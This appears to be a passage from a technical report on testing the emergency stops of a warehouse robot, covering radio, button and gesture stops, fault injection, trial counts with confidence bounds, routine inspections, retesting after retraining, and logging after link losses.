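| Radio stop | Switches off the handset, shields it, freezes its program, or freezes the robot's onboard computer | The robot stops within 1.8 m and waits for a restart |
| Radio stop | Discards, slows down or delays messages, then presses stop | The same, measured from the button press |
| Button | Presses it with the radio off and the onboard computer frozen | The motors lose power |
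| Button | Disconnects one of its two circuits, or bridges one contactor | The robot still stops, then refuses to restart |
| Gesture stop | Holds up an arm with the radio off | The robot stops within the distance set for gestures |
| Gesture stop | Covers the lens or freezes the camera program | The robot stops by itself |

The tester has to press stop on a slow link because delayed "run" messages can keep resetting the watchdog.

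A fault may be harmless in one phase of a task and dangerous in another. Ding and colleagues therefore planned separate trials for walking, picking up the cube and putting it down, with 20 to 30 trials in each situation. The warehouse robot has at least six phases: accelerating, driving at full speed, turning, descending a ramp, picking up a load and docking. Testing the seven radio faults in the table in each of these six phases gives 42 combinations. Running each combination eight times requires 336 trials, which would take about 17 hours at three minutes per trial.

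Radio reception also depends on which way the robot faces. In ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Radio Communications Line-of-Sight Range* (2021), a remotely driven robot follows a circle of 3 m radius and performs tasks facing four directions. The operator starts near the distance at which control or video fails and moves closer in 6 m steps until the robot completes every task. The test measures steering and vision, but the tester can also send a stop command while the robot faces each direction.

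The basic version takes place in the open, with no metal objects within 50 m, so its result does not apply among steel shelves. ASTM also recommends variants near strong transmitters, such as emergency vehicles and phone masts. In the warehouse, the tester should repeat the test during the busiest shift, and test the gesture stop in low sun, at night and with a bright lamp behind the person. Another ASTM standard, *F3218-19* (2019), provides a way to record conditions such as interference and the ground surface.

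### What to measure

Each trial should record the delay and the stopping distance as well as a pass or fail. Ding and colleagues planned to record robot logs, network timing and high-speed video against a common clock, which shows how long each part of the stop took. The longest delay matters more than the average. After 299 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of later stops will take longer than the longest one measured.

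Recording only whether each test passed can hide faults. All 149 of IGATE's scored test flights produced the expected change of mode, yet Salih and colleagues found six problems that appeared only in flight. In one, the program kept checking a part of the picture that the operator's face had already left. They found such problems because they had logged every frame.

The tester measures false stops by running the robot for hours of ordinary work in which nobody commands a stop. If the robot runs for 24 hours without a false stop, the tester can be 95% confident that it averages fewer than one per eight-hour shift.

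### How many trials are enough

If all n trials succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, the chance of n straight successes would be below 5%.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row corresponds to the link-loss trials in the Siemens cell. If all 336 radio trials of the warehouse robot succeeded, they would show an overall failure rate below 1%, as long as the mix of faults and phases resembles real use. They would show much less about any single combination, because eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of 31%. The tester should therefore add trials where a missed stop would do the most harm, such as on the ramp.

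A stop that meets the 1% failure limit can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials to show a failure rate below 1%, and one that allows two needs 628. The tester has to choose the plan before starting, because someone who plans 299 trials and extends them to 473 after a failure has a 7.6% chance of accepting a stop that fails 1% of the time, rather than a 5% chance. If an engineer repairs the cause of a failure, the count restarts at zero because the earlier trials tested a different design.

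For very reliable systems, physical trials may be impractical. *14 CFR 417.309* (2011), a US rule on the systems that end a rocket's flight in an emergency, required an analysis predicting a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Demonstrating that reliability through trials would take 2,995 trials without a failure. A robot's radio stop is easier to test repeatedly, because a rig can press the handset's button thousands of times overnight while the robot stands on blocks. However, this does not test the brakes or reception elsewhere in the building.

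### What counts as an independent trial

These sample sizes hold only if the trials are independent and represent real use. exida's *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels Achieved* points out that the sample sizes for software in IEC 61508-7 similarly assume uniformly distributed test inputs. Athena's thousand switchings in each radio scenario could reveal an occasional lost message but not a dead zone in another part of the building.

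Test samples are least independent when they are neighbouring video frames. The 95% confidence interval for IGATE's accuracy in flight is 84% to 86% if every frame counts as separate evidence, but 78% to 96% if only the 42 held gestures count. Salih and colleagues regard the held gesture as the independent unit.

Gestures by the same person are not fully independent either. Suppose the tester collects 300 gestures without a miss, each person makes m of them, and the results of any two gestures by one person have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 gestures then provide about as much evidence as 300 / (1 + 0.2 × (m − 1)) independent ones.

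| People | Gestures each | Equivalent independent gestures | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 44 | 6.6% |
| 100 | 3 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |

A hundred people who each signal three times therefore provide far better evidence than ten people who each signal thirty times. None of them should appear in the training data, for the reasons Varga gives. The tester should also spread the trials over several aisles and days, because 300 people in one aisle on one sunny morning share the same light. Participants should wear working clothes and gloves.

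### Injecting faults on purpose

A self-monitoring stop also has to detect its own faults, which testers can check by causing some. Wen and Tan (2026) did this in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, using a prototype they built at Chalmers University of Technology with Volvo Group. Two different processors on one chip each read the emergency stop button and exchange their status every 5 ms. If they disagree for 30 ms, they enter a fault state that lasts until someone resets them. Each processor also compares two copies of its working data every millisecond, checks its program for changes and runs self-tests.

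Wen and Tan disconnected input wires and typed commands that simulated memory and processor faults. The prototype entered the fault state in every reported case. However, most of the commands set the flag that a self-test would set after detecting a fault, so they tested the prototype's response to the flag but not whether the self-test could detect a fault.

The tests therefore do not establish the diagnostic coverage of 96% on one channel and 93% on the other. Wen and Tan calculated these figures from typical values in ISO 13849-1. They assigned 99% to both the inputs and the outputs of each channel. They assigned the logic 90% on the first channel and 80% on the second, whose processor self-test is less thorough. They then took a simple mean for each channel, whereas the standard weights each part by its failure rate.

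They derive PL d from this coverage, a category 3 architecture and a mean time to dangerous failure capped at 100 years. They call the claim conservative, but two of its inputs are weak. They use 99% coverage for the outputs, although the prototype cannot check whether its outputs have switched. With 0% for the outputs, the coverage would drop to 63% and 60%, far below their target of 90%. Their score of 80 for measures against common-cause failures includes 25 points for protection against electromagnetic interference, which they did not test. Without those points, the score would be 55, below the required 65.

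The design also shows why a fault test has to include the motors. In the fault state, the prototype's stop signal is off, as it is during normal operation, and only a separate health signal changes. If an engineer connected the motors to the stop signal alone, a detected fault would not stop the machine. The prototype has indicator lamps instead of motors, so its tests could not reveal this mistake.

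To measure coverage, a tester would have to inject real faults, such as flipped bits in memory, at random and in the proportions in which they occur. The sample sizes are the same as for stops. If the system detects all 299 injected faults, its coverage is above 99% at 95% confidence.

### Routine tests

New faults develop once the robot is in use, and some stay hidden until a test or an emergency. If hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the average probability that a stop is unavailable is about 0.0044 with yearly tests and 0.00008 with weekly ones, or one failed stop in 12,000 attempts. These figures come from multiplying the failure rate by half the test interval, which HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, considers valid only when the result is small. They fall in the SIL 2 and SIL 4 bands, respectively, listed in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations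 and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), but more frequent testing is not enough by itself to achieve a higher SIL.

The calculation assumes that the test reveals every fault. In an HSE example, a valve fails 0.016 times a year and gets a full test every four years, so it is unavailable 3.2% of the time. A quick test that closes the valve only partway would reveal faults that account for 0.009 of the 0.016 failures a year. The other 0.007 would still make the valve unavailable 0.007 × 4/2 = 1.4% of the time, however often staff ran the quick test.

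Pressing the warehouse robot's button while it stands still is a quick test of this kind, because it does not reveal worn brakes. If the weekly test finds 90% of dangerous faults and a yearly inspection finds the rest, the average unavailability is 0.0005, six times higher than with a complete weekly test. Staff should therefore do the weekly test with the robot moving:

1. Press each button in turn and check that the robot stops before a mark on the floor.
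2. Switch off the handset while the robot is driving.
3. Leave the handset off, restart the robot under local control and stop it with a raised arm.
4. Test each contactor separately, since the robot still stops if one has welded shut and the other works.

Field results may show that the assumed failure rate was wrong. A guideline from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, written mainly for the oil and gas industry, covers how to classify failures, update failure rates and adjust test intervals. Suppose 50 robots run around the clock for a year, or 438,000 hours, and the weekly tests find three hidden dangerous faults. At the assumed rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a fleet of this size would have three or more such faults in only about one year in a hundred. The observed rate is nearly seven times higher, so the operator would have to find and remove the cause or test daily to bring unavailability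 back to 0.00008.

### What to repeat after an update

Retraining changes a learned controller in ways that nobody can determine by inspecting its parameters, so earlier trials are weak evidence about the new version. Which tests to repeat depends on what the changed part can affect.

| Change | Repeat in full | Spot check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained gesture program | Missed gestures with new people, false stops, delay | Radio stop, buttons |
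| Retrained driving controller | Every kind of stop in every phase at full speed and load, including the switch to the fallback controller | Handset range, button wiring |
| New radio or network software | Radio faults, range, length of signal gaps | Buttons, gesture stop |
| New brakes, tyres, loads or floor | Stopping distance for every kind of stop | One link loss in each phase |

A retrained driving controller may corner faster or accelerate harder, so the robot may need more room to stop even though its brakes are unchanged. The controller may also use more computing time and delay the gesture program on the same computer. Spot checks are enough only if the controller cannot change the watchdog, the stop inputs or the contactors; otherwise, the tester has to repeat every test.

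For the gesture program, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same recordings before any driving trials. The new version can miss fewer gestures overall but still miss some that the old version recognised. For example, if the old version misses 12 gestures out of 300 and the new one misses 9, six of those nine may be new errors. Each final test still needs new people, because developers who choose among several versions by their results on the same recordings are in effect fitting the program to those recordings.

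The tester also has to know which version is running. For each launch, Salih and colleagues recorded the code version, the settings and a digital fingerprint of the gesture classifier's file. An automatic check reports an error if this record does not match the detailed logs.

### What to log after a real link loss

The robot should store its own log, because it cannot send one while the link is down. After a link loss, staff should save these data before anyone restarts the robot:

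- the time and counter of the last valid message, and the signal strength before it
- when the watchdog expired, when the brakes engaged and when the motors lost power
- speed, position, load and phase of the task at each of these times
- the commands from the learned controller and the movement that followed
- the battery charge of the handset and the robot
- the versions of all software, including the learned controller
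- the last seconds of video, and the camera program's result for each frame
- which stops people tried, in what order, and which one worked
- who restarted the robot, and what they had checked first

The handset should also keep a log, with its clock synchronised to the robot's. If the handset's log shows a sent stop message that is missing from the robot's log, the fault lies in the link or the receiver. If both logs contain the message, the investigator can move on to the controller, the contactors and the brakes.

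Every link loss in service is also a trial under real conditions. Twenty robots that each lose their link twice a week provide 2,080 trials a year. If all of them end in a proper stop, the failure rate is below about 0.15% at 95% confidence, provided the losses are independent and the software has not changed. The robots have to record every link loss automatically, because staff are unlikely to report the ones that ended well.
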